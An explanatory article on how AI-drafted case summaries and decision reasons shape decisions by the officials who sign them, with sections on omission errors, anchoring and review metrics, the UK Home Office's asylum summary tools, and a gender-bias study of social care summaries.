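# Generative AI Drafts of the Case Summaries and Decisions That Officials Sign

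## What the model drafts and what the signature is for

A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and can write new text on request. Since 2024, government agencies, courts, hospitals and insurers have used these models to draft the paperwork behind decisions about individual people, such as interview notes, case file summaries, police reports, proposed rulings and the reasons for refusing a claim. A person, such as a caseworker, judge, doctor or police officer, usually still makes the final decision. They read the draft, change it or leave it alone, and sign it.

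The model writes a draft, and the approver reviews and signs it. A case summary is a short account of a file, and the approver reads it before the file or instead of the file. A decision rationale gives the reasons for a result. By signing, the approver vouches that a person who can answer for the decision has looked at the case and reached this result. How far this is true depends on how much was already settled in the draft when the approver opened it. There is little direct evidence on this, and much of it comes from medicine and from experiments with paid online volunteers.

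### One case, from file to letter

In an invented claim for unemployment benefits, a bakery worker says her supervisor sent her home and texted her not to come back, but the bakery says she quit. In most US states a worker who quits without good cause gets no benefits, so the claim depends on whether she quit. The file contains an interview in Spanish, the employer's form, some pay records and, on page 31, a screenshot of the text message.

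The process starts with an interview. Software turns the recording into a transcript and may translate it. In *AI and Government Workers*, a survey of AI in US state and local offices, Shorey (2025) points out that the difference between "fired" and "laid off" can affect an unemployment claim, and that such terms are hard to translate by machine. Models that transcribe speech also sometimes hallucinate, meaning they invent content, and can produce whole sentences that nobody spoke. If the interview was in Spanish, an official who doesn't speak it cannot catch either mistake by reading the English.

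Shorey reports that in 2025 New Hampshire's employment department was exploring chatbots that would question workers and employers in contested claims and summarize their answers for human reviewers. Under that design, the model's questions would also partly determine what gets into the file.

A model can then propose an outcome, allow or deny. Some systems first fetch documents from a chosen collection, such as a state's benefit law, and have the model answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A Los Angeles nonprofit built such a tool to help case managers with benefit rules (the handbook for one county programme runs to 417 pages). The tool supplies information and leaves the decision to the case manager. After proposing an outcome, a model can draft the reasons for it and then the letter, which may be all the worker ever sees.

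By the time the approver opens the bakery case, a model may have written five documents, each built on the one before. If the model left the text message out of the summary, it will be missing from the proposed outcome, the reasons and the letter too. The documents will agree with one another, which will look reassuring.

### Drafts by people and drafts by models

Officials have long signed text that other people wrote. Civil servants write letters for ministers, and clerks draft opinions for judges. Staff at the US Social Security Administration draft the written decisions in disability appeals. Few people think that having someone else write the text is enough to make these decisions a sham.

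When a clerk needs an afternoon to summarise a file, the clerk's time limits how many files reach the judge. A language model needs seconds or minutes, so the approver's reading time becomes the limit and the pressure to hurry falls on the approver. Shorey cites an argument by the information scholar Ben Green that policies relying on human oversight shift responsibility for a technology from the companies that make it and the institutions that buy it to the workers who use it.

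Using a single model also puts the same drafter behind every case. Clerks have different habits, and a judge soon learns which of them is careless about dates, but a model's drafts have the same tendencies in every file. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), written with psychologists, examines such tendencies in summaries of life-story interviews by analysing the "default" framing that models bring to them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work on data labelling in which people correcting machine suggestions made more systematic errors than people labelling alone. An office that finds a systematic error can fix it everywhere at once, but until then the error recurs across thousands of cases, with no colleague's different draft to expose it.

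A judge can also ask a clerk why the summary leaves out page 31. A model will generate an answer to the same question, but that answer is new text and may have little to do with how the model produced the summary.

### How a draft shapes a decision

The first influence is which facts from the file the draft includes and which it omits. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could help trace themes through a family's case but could not correctly identify which case notes bore on the family's goals. They did worse as cases grew more complex, which is when a busy caseworker most wants a summary. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes how a fact omitted by police can make a weak case look strong and, once the defence has the evidence, affect a lawyer's advice on whether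 to plead guilty. It also notes that officers leave things out without AI, and that a new tool may make people more alert to the problem.

Framing covers how the draft words, orders and weights the facts it includes. "Claimant alleges she was told not to return; employer confirms she resigned" and "Supervisor told claimant not to return; employer disputes this" could both summarise the bakery file. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such shifts in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They used a classifier to label each source text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the labels differed for about 22% of summaries. About 6% of summaries clearly favoured the opening third of the source over the middle third. The sources were news interviews and product reviews, and the models were of the GPT-3.5 and Llama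 3 generation, so the rates are out of date. In the interviews, the most common shift was from negative to neutral, which may matter for anyone summarising accounts of hardship.

The instructions a model receives also affect its summaries. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) gave models different legal roles in the prompt and found that the facts in their summaries and the side the summaries seemed to favour changed with the role. An agency's prompt may also assign a role, and the approver may never see it.

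The draft also proposes an outcome, which can anchor the official, meaning that they adjust too little from the first answer they see. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) retells the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25%, while people who saw 65 guessed 45%, even though the wheel carried no information. A draft marked "deny" does carry information, so it should influence the official at least as much.

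Retrieved past cases may also have shaped the "deny" before it reached the approver. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models invented policies, new requests and a few past cases with their recorded outcomes. The models' decisions shifted towards those outcomes. This happened even on requests that a model had decided the same way twice without any past cases, where the effect was about 28 percentage points for one model, Luna, and 31 for another, Haiku. The intervals are wide (roughly 11 to 44 points for Luna), but the direction is clear. If an office's past denials were too harsh, a system that retrieves them will tend to propose similar denials.

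Finally, the draft influences the reasons given for the decision. Officials who write their own rationale test the decision as they write, and sometimes they change the result because they can't find reasons for it. A model supplies fluent reasons for whichever outcome it has proposed, and it could probably have done the same for the opposite outcome on the same file. The approver then reads an argument instead of building one, so a worker who appeals will be challenging reasons that nobody held before the approver signed them.

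### Why an omission is harder to catch

Suppose the draft in the bakery case falsely states that the worker handed in a resignation letter on 3 May. The approver only has to look for the letter in one place, and if it isn't there, the draft is wrong. Some false statements are even easier to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial note-taking tools that recorded a physical examination after a telephone consultation.

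If every sentence in the draft is accurate but the draft leaves out the text message, the approver can notice the gap only by reading the file as far as page 31, recognizing that the message matters, and seeing that the draft lacks it. This is much of the work the summary was meant to save. An experienced approver can do a little better by knowing which standard documents such a file should contain and asking, for example, where the employer's dismissal notice is. But that doesn't help them notice the unusual fact that makes a case different.

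Omissions also seem to be common. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. The gap was much smaller in another evaluation they cite, of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, with omissions in 47% of summaries and hallucinations in 42%. Much as above, they explain that omissions are hard to detect because a reader can check the fixed list of claims in a summary but has no such list of what was left out.

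Language models also have trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues paired 500 clinical notes with copies that each had one planted flaw. They removed a fact from 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202. They then asked language models to score the notes in eight ways. The models scored the flawed copy below the original 79 to 94% of the time when it contained something false, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it lacked something true, where chance would give 50%. They explain that "an omission leaves nothing to point at". Rewording the instructions did not produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note did help, but the more sensitive of their two methods still found only 37% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6%.

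Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the false statements, so they missed most of both. Human reviewers may therefore be no worse at catching omissions than at catching false statements. That seems compatible with the argument above, because a physician reviewing a short message with the record at hand can check everything. The experiment doesn't show that an approver who reads only the summary of a 300-page file would catch omissions at the same rate.

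Human drafters omit things too, which matters when comparing them with models. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public research collections and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with the recorded consultation. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. People checking for omissions also have to agree on which details matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same clinical details without a written rubric, they agreed barely more than chance would produce.

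Researchers are now trying to find the errors in AI summaries for the people who approve them. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes some hallucination and surfaces omissions and unsupported claims for the person checking. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the record a doctor would have put in the summary, then used it to flag those missing from the AI summary. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, two doctors looked at the model's top ten candidates for each summary. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as real omissions, compared with 3.3 for a method that had a language model judge importance. Such a list is useful, but it is also a selection, so an approver who checks only the flagged sentences may miss omissions that the model didn't flag.

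### Deference, anchoring and over-reliance

An approver who signs most drafts unchanged may be acting sensibly. Collins makes this case in criticizing an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers used a model's prediction to help them predict whether students would pass a course. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and arranged the practice rounds to match, but in the real task it was right about 60% of the time. When the model was wrong, workers who had its help did worse than unaided workers, which the researchers called anchoring bias. Collins replies that it isn't biased to follow advice when you have good grounds to think it is 85% accurate, and that the aided workers did much better than unaided ones when the model was right. Every measure that made people resist bad advice also made them resist good advice. He adds that in most statistical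 tasks people depart from a good model too often.

Anchoring pulls a person's judgment toward a starting point even when that point deserves no weight, as in the wheel experiment, whereas deference means giving a tool the weight its record has earned. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases the approver agrees with the draft.

An approver who signs every draft may do better than she would alone, but she adds nothing to the drafts' accuracy. Suppose the drafts propose the right outcome in 90 cases out of 100, and she would get 85 right working alone. Signing everything yields 90 correct decisions, the same number the office would get with no approver. She improves on that only if she overturns more wrong drafts than right ones. If she overturns 12 drafts, of which 8 were wrong and 4 right, the office ends up with 94 correct decisions. If 4 were wrong and 8 right,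 it ends up with 86.

Collins's argument also depends on a known track record. His examples are predictions that someone later scores against the truth. An office that has never checked its drafts against the files has no such record, so its approvers are deferring to an impression of how accurate the drafts are.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Research on aviation and monitoring tasks found two forms of it, which correspond to the two kinds of draft error. People miss problems the system fails to flag, and they act on wrong advice. Over-reliance is the narrower term for accepting a wrong output when the person would have been right unaided, so measuring it requires a baseline. *From Text to Trust* (2025) had some participants work alone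 and calculated how often their answers happened to match wrong recommendations they had never seen. Only agreement above that rate counts as over-reliance. With one form of assistance, participants agreed with wrong advice at a rate below this baseline.

Beck and colleagues give the best indication of which errors reviewers miss. They had 2,784 online participants check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants were told the figures came from an AI, though the researchers had prepared them by hand. Half the participants had to supply the right value whenever they marked a figure wrong. That small extra effort made them flag fewer figures and accept more wrong ones, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not suffer. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants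 made no difference.

The type of error mattered far more than any of this. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of cases where the figure came from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Trained benefits officers know the rules better than online volunteers do, but if the pattern carries over, approvers will catch misspelt names more often than misapplied rules, including the kind that makes the bakery worker lose her benefit.

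### Measuring what approvers do

Several figures can describe how approvers treat drafts. The usage rate is the share of available drafts that approvers use. The unedited share is the share they sign or send unchanged. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the draft from the final text, usually divided by length. Researchers have measured editing most closely in doctors' replies to patients, where *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance and message length as common measures.

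The catch rate is the share of erroneous drafts that the approver corrects. Its complement is what Beck and colleagues call undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. They also measure overcorrection, the share of correct suggestions that people reject, which is worth tracking alongside the catch rate. The outcome-change rate is the share of cases in which the approver reaches a different result from the one the draft proposes.

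Edit distance can be a misleading measure of how much an edit matters. Changing "quit" to "was dismissed" in a 200-word draft takes one substitution and one insertion, an edit distance of 2 words in 200, or 0.01, but it reverses the outcome of the bakery case. Polishing every paragraph might give 0.30 without changing the outcome.

Suppose two approvers each receive 100 drafts, and 10 in each set contain an error that reverses the outcome. Approver A edits 60 drafts for style, rewriting about one word in five, and also fixes the error in 2 of them. Approver B edits 8 drafts, changing one word in twenty, and fixes an error in each.

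| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rate | 100% | 100% |
| Unedited share | 40% | 92% |
| Average edit distance over all 100 drafts | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Catch rate | 20% (2 of 10) | 80% (8 of 10) |
| Outcome-change rate | 2% | 8% |
| Wrong decisions signed | 8 | 2 |

A manager who looks only at the editing log will praise A and suspect B of rubber-stamping. But A made 60 edits and still signed eight wrong decisions, most or all of which may be in drafts that A improved stylistically. B left 92% of drafts unedited but read them carefully. B still missed two wrong drafts, so two people got the wrong result. Because each official had only ten wrong drafts, the exact 95% intervals for the catch rate are wide, from about 3% to 56% for A and from 44% to 97% for B, and they overlap. Software can compute the unedited share and the edit distance automatically, but the catch rate requires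 somebody to reread the files and establish which drafts were wrong. An office that skips that audit will report only the unedited share and the edit distance.

Even the full table does not measure how much the drafts influence approvers. An outcome-change rate of zero could come from an approver who follows every draft blindly or from one who would have reached the same results alone. Telling them apart requires a comparison with decisions made without a draft. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) formally defines the effect of a recommendation on judges as the difference between the decisions they make alone and those they make with the machine. An office could test this by sending approvers 200 similar claims, a random half with a draft and half without. If they allow 60 of the 100 claims without a draft and 50 of the 100 with one, the drafts are a likely cause of the difference,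 however much or little anyone edited them. But chance alone could produce a ten-point gap in a sample this small, so a real trial would need more files. It would also need an audit to tell whether the drafts made the decisions better or worse.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the research on risk scores in American criminal courts and find that the scores have at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. This is some reason to doubt that officials simply follow machine advice. But the finding may not apply to case summaries. A judge who is given a risk score still has the file, can see the defendant, and can weigh things the score leaves out, whereas an official may read a case summary instead of the file.

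### Why writers on AI risk care

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI a reason to care about this paperwork. It describes a slow loss of human control, whereas most such worries concern a sudden seizure of control by an AI system. The paper argues that states serve people partly because human officials staff every level and apply the rules with some discretion, which keeps institutions tied to human interests. As AI takes over the thinking, that tie weakens, even if each system follows its local instructions. Democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful", and where officials do review AI decisions, the review may itself depend on more AI. A drafted decision is a small, concrete instance. The approver still signs, but the model has already chosen the facts, proposed the result and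 written the reasons. No one ever decided to hand over those choices, since each office was only trying to clear its backlog.

The claim that people could gradually lose power to AI remains contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Bengio and colleagues call the idea that small losses of autonomy could add up to society-wide effects highly speculative, and say that methods for detecting such effects are lacking. Kulveit and colleagues ask for measures of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. For a benefits office or a court, the nearest equivalent is the trial that compares work done with and without drafts.

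## Asylum interview summaries at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides who gets asylum in the UK. It had the equivalent of 2,028 full-time asylum caseworkers at the end of 2025, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Sheffield asks about asylum applications* (2026). They decide whether each claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution at home, based on whether the claimant's account is credible and on conditions in the country they left.

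Caseworkers now have two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run past 50 pages, into a short case summary. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat tool that answers caseworkers' questions about a country by summarising the Home Office's own country notes. Both run on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The report is the result of a six-month investigation by the group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the tools suspended.

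Caseworkers can use APS while preparing for the interview and again while writing the decision. They use ACS after the interview, when they return to the transcript to decide the claim. Caseworkers still write the reasons, though the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a set of written answers to Parliament, mentions a letter-writing assistant in development.

The caseworker signs the decision but not the interview summary. The share of summaries left unedited and the edit distance are therefore useless measures here, because caseworkers have little reason to correct a summary that the claimant will never see. The useful measures are whether caseworkers notice the summary's mistakes and whether it changes their decisions.

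### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried both tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Each pilot ran in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available. Some caseworkers had the tool, others worked without it, and everyone logged their own cases.

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Country search (APS) |
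|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved are 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which fell from roughly 72 minutes to 49. Of the 37 minutes saved with APS, about 12 came before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

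The Home Office's survey covered only 26 ACS users, so its percentages are less firm than they look. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were six caseworkers. Calculated the same way, 20 said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, 17 wanted to keep using it, and only 11 thought it contained the right amount of information. The Home Office left out the six replies to a second survey.

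The summaries also did not say where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers chose this to keep the tool technically simple for the pilot, and said they could revisit it. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Without a question or page number, checking one sentence of a summary can mean searching the whole interview.

APS did give references, and its users had to open the full country note before relying on an answer. They said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. Two of the 39 who answered the survey were not confident in its accuracy. This measures only confidence, and the evaluation reports no check of the answers against the notes. A caseworker who doesn't know the note well may feel confident in a wrong answer. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that the country notes APS summarises are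 themselves summaries and are slow to be updated.

### The errors that caseworkers never saw

Technical specialists read every ACS summary before any caseworker did. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible way to protect the claimants in the pilot, but it means the pilot cannot show how caseworkers handle faulty summaries.

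The 9% is therefore the model's error rate, as judged by one group of specialists, and doesn't measure how many of the errors caseworkers would catch. The pilot results are consistent with caseworkers noticing nine in ten of the faulty summaries, which might make the tool fairly safe, or only two in ten, in which case about 7% of all summaries would have misled someone. The Home Office could have measured the share they catch, without risk to anyone, by giving caseworkers closed files with the faulty summaries left in.

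The specialists may also have missed some errors. Byline Times' *Why the Home Office's 'AI Asylum Success Story' Was Anything But*, by the campaign group Foxglove, cites a news report that half of the caseworkers in the trial complained of wrong information in the summaries. The published evaluation has no such figure, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the claim.

### Decisions with and without a summary

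To compare decisions between the two groups, the Home Office had assessors review a sample for quality. They upheld a similar share in each group and did not attribute any of the failures to the tool. The Home Office did not publish the sample size. It also compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference between the groups.

That second comparison could have missed a large effect. If about half of all claims succeed, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points between groups of 334 and 95 cases could easily be chance, and counting only one nationality leaves even fewer cases. The evaluation doesn't describe random assignment, so the groups may also have differed to begin with. The Home Office acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test for differences across all characteristics. Gender is one that matters, because researchers have found that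 some models summarise men's and women's social care records differently.

The evaluation also included 11 interviews, in which no caseworker thought the summaries had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because people usually don't notice when a number or a first impression has anchored their judgment. The evaluation's opening says that the tools "did not appear" to affect decision quality, but its conclusion says that the ACS tool "did not impact" it. The data support only the first wording, and only for summaries that specialists had already screened.

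### What a dropped detail can do

Many asylum claims have few supporting documents, so the decision rests on whether the caseworker believes the account. The Independent reported on two people who said a gang had threatened them and their families. The Home Office refused their claim in 2023, calling their accounts "inconsistent and unsupported by documentary evidence". The refusal predates the ACS pilots, but it shows how much can depend on an inconsistency.

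In an invented example, a teacher claiming asylum says the police detained him for organising a strike. At question 31 he says this happened in March, but at question 96 he says it was October. At question 97 the interpreter clarifies that there were two arrests, and that the teacher had thought question 96 was about the second.

A model might write, "The claimant gave two different dates for his detention, March and October." This is true, but without question 97 a reader would naturally conclude that he changed his story, and a caseworker could quote the two dates in a refusal. If the model instead wrote only that police detained him in March, he would sound consistent, but the summary would leave out the second arrest, which may be the best evidence that the police would come for him again.

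Smoothing can also help a claimant who doesn't deserve it. Suppose the claimant gave two dates for one arrest, with no clarification at question 97. A summary that says "detained in 2023" hides the contradiction. The caseworker then never asks about the weakest point in the claim, and someone with an invented story may get asylum.

A caseworker who reads the transcript closely will find question 97, but one who uses the summary to decide which parts to read closely may miss it, particularly without a reference to the transcript. The claimant would spot the problem at once, but he doesn't get to read the summary.

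### From pilot to general use

The Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers access to APS from July 2025. Ministers planned to launch ACS in January 2026, but later moved the planned date to April.

Ministerial answers from that April conflict on whether ACS had launched. On 20 April Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, wrote that it had not yet rolled out. On 28 April he answered two questions about it, saying in one answer that the tool "has not yet been operationalised" and in the other that it had become operational "as of today 27/04". An MP had tabled the first question on 20 April and the second on 24 April, so officials probably drafted the first answer before the launch and did not update it. Open Rights Group also dates the rollout to April 2026. Both tools were in general use by the autumn.

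The ministers' answers support the claim that every caseworker has access to the tools, but not Open Rights Group's broader claim that the tools are used in every asylum decision. Neither ministers nor the group gives a usage rate, and in the pilot only 54% of APS survey respondents said they would continue using APS.

After the launch, specialists stopped screening summaries in advance and checked a small sample instead. They checked 203 between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed. At a second review, 30 of 56 failed again, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Those 30 are 15% of the original sample. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the 95% intervals are about 17% to 28% for the 22% figure and 11% to 20% for the 15% figure.

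Open Rights Group compares these rates with the pilot's 9% and concludes that the live tool does worse. That may be right, but the specialists used a different test from the pilot's. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the Home Office as explaining that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for a low relevance score. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The 22% may therefore undercount the omissions that would matter most to the invented teacher. It may also include summaries that were accurate but unhelpful.

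Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 checks covered 0.3% of summaries. It based this on the about 70,000 cases that the Home Office handled over the four months, but the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many of them had a summary. If only a quarter did, the checks would still have covered just over 1%.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, and Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. Even if ACS had produced only 10,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean 1,500 bad ones. Caseworkers may have noticed the others and used the transcript instead without reporting them, but the Home Office would learn very little about errors from the inbox alone.

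APS is now checked less than before. In April Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, and in August his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that this testing had ended. Mistakes about country information can also decide a case. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* describes a Moroccan woman who said she had fled forced marriage and abuse. The Home Office refused her claim based on a country note dated July 2021, which a judge found did not exist. There is no known link to APS, and somebody may have used a different chatbot. Trying to open the cited note, as the design of APS requires, would have exposed the problem.

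The promised speed hasn't shown up in the overall figures either. Open Rights Group calculates that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. The minutes saved in the pilot are therefore a poor guide to how quickly the asylum system decides claims, though these figures don't show that ACS slows anyone down, since staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect them.

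### The legal opinion and the government's replies

In March 2026, a month before the ACS launch, three barristers argued that the Home Office was probably breaking the law. Open Rights Group commissioned their opinion and published it as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). The EU classes AI tools that help examine asylum claims as high-risk, but the UK has no general AI statute, so the barristers relied on older public law, data protection and equality law, and the government's AI Playbook. Their opinion is a legal argument for a campaigning client, and no court has to accept it.

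They start from the fact that ACS and APS write new text, which may "filter out" crucial information, whereas an index or a search function would point the caseworker to the original words. The law requires a caseworker to consider every material fact. If the caseworker relies on a summary that leaves one out, or on a material error in the summary, the decision may be unlawful even though the caseworker acted in good faith.

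EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out two further arguments. The Tameside duty, named after a 1970s court case, requires public bodies to make reasonable enquiries before they act. The barristers say it required the Home Office to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination and whether something other than AI could save as much time. They also argue that fairness gives claimants a right to know that officials are using AI and to see the summary, because claimants are well placed to correct it.

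The government's main reply is that the tools are only aids. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. If caseworkers do this, much of the argument about omitted facts no longer applies, because they will have seen question 97 anyway. Hardly anyone defends deciding from the summary alone. Tony Vaughan, a Labour MP and senior barrister, said that AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents", as Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported.

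That reply is hard to reconcile with the claimed saving. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead. However, the Home Office says that ACS speeds up "(re)familiarisation", and a caseworker who has already read an interview might use the summary as a refresher instead of rereading the transcript, which would be fairly harmless. The evaluation doesn't separate first readings from later ones, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from each.

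Caseworkers also have reasons to hurry. EIN reported that an inspection covering June to December 2025 found decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" as the Home Office cleared its backlog. The summaries didn't cause the decline, because ACS launched later, but they went to staff who were already struggling to do the job well.

On the duty to investigate, the government has mostly pointed to the pilots. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris gave the 9% and 23% figures and said the Cabinet Office's evaluation experts had reviewed and agreed the methods. In its own evaluation, the Home Office had called the pilots small and recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, then monitoring them closely and evaluating them again. The 203 checks are a start on that monitoring. Illingworth reports that there is no independent audit, and that the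 Home Office justified this by saying the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration".

The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt that specifies what the model should include in its summaries, and it has released its data protection assessments only with redactions. When someone requested more information about the pilot evaluation under freedom of information law, the Information Commissioner's Office sided with the Home Office (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

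The government has been clearest about disclosure. Norris wrote that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. In August Turley confirmed that it does not specifically tell claimants when it has used AI on their claim. This policy treats the summary much like a caseworker's private notes, which claimants also have no part in writing. The comparison works if the caseworker has read the full record of the interview and uses the summary as a reminder. But if the caseworker read the summary first, or read only the summary, the claimant can correct the official record but not the version that shaped the decision.

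## Social care summaries in England and a child protection report in Australia

The Home Office's asylum pilots were too small to show whether a summary reads differently for a woman than for a man. Even a bigger pilot might not have shown this, because men and women bring different histories to the interview. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, avoided this problem in social care records by giving models the same person's notes twice, once describing the person as a man and once as a woman.

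### One person, two genders

English councils arrange care for older people who can no longer manage alone, after a social worker assesses what each person needs. Case files can span decades, so staff cannot read them in full. Rickman cites cases in which people came to avoidable harm because workers did not know about something in the records. A good summary could prevent some of that harm.

Rickman started with records written between 2010 and 2020 about 3,046 older people receiving care from one London council. Each assessment includes a "pen portrait", a description of the person's needs in the social worker's own words. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and dropped any whose situation would not be comparable if the person's gender were changed, such as notes mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

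Llama 3, a model from Meta, then corrected the spelling and wrote a second version of each note with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Software compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and Rickman discarded every pair whose word counts did not match. That left 617 pairs, of which 361 were originally about women.

Four models summarised both versions of every note at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two, BART and T5, date from 2019 and served as a benchmark. The other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024.

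Rickman used a counterfactual standard of fairness, under which changing the person's gender should not change the probability of any possible output. This is hard to check for whole paragraphs, so Rickman compared the wording of the summaries instead. Software rated the sentences as positive or negative, and Rickman counted words on themes such as health, then counted every word separately. The two versions of the notes used the same words equally often, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model that wrote them.

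| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used 5% more words about physical health, 8% more about mental health and 10% more about appearance for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any theme or any single word. BART and T5 fell between the two.

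Gemma's average gap is small. It wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, and those about men had about one extra physical health word in every five or six summaries. Some individual words differed much more by gender. Gemma wrote "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite" more for women, 753 times against 478 for men, often in sentences about a woman who copes despite her illnesses.

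In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same note was about a woman, it wrote that "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A care manager with time for only one more visit that week would probably choose the man.

A single pair of summaries is weak evidence, because these models give a different answer each time they run, and two summaries of the same man's note might differ just as widely. The evidence against Gemma comes from the totals, which Rickman tested with a correction for the thousands of words compared. About 400 invented notes produced the same pattern in Gemma's summaries and again none in Llama 3's.

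Rickman also checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for the men. A search for 54 medical terms in all four models' summaries found only 18 that were missing from the original note. So the gap comes mostly from what Gemma left out or described vaguely for the women. For example, a man's summary lists delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentions "health complications". Gemma also tended to open women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes...") and men's by describing the person.

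The sentiment scores could easily mislead. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women, but this could work against them, because councils give care according to need and a cheerful summary could keep someone from getting help. The two sentiment tools also barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.09), and the word counts are better evidence.

An approver would struggle to notice any of this. "Health complications" is true, and the woman's summary looks odd only next to the one Gemma would have written for a man with the same records, which care managers never see. An office would have to run a test like Rickman's to find the pattern.

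### What happens after the summary

Rickman did not test whether social workers would give women less care after reading these summaries. It is reasonable to think they might, because care managers use records to judge how urgent a case is. A social worker who then meets Mrs Smith can see how well she walks. Rickman thinks it is optimistic to expect the meeting to undo the first impression entirely, but nobody measured this either.

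Researchers could find out by asking social workers to set weekly hours of care from the summaries alone. They would need to put the same name on both versions to separate the effect of Gemma's wording from the social workers' own assumptions about men and women.

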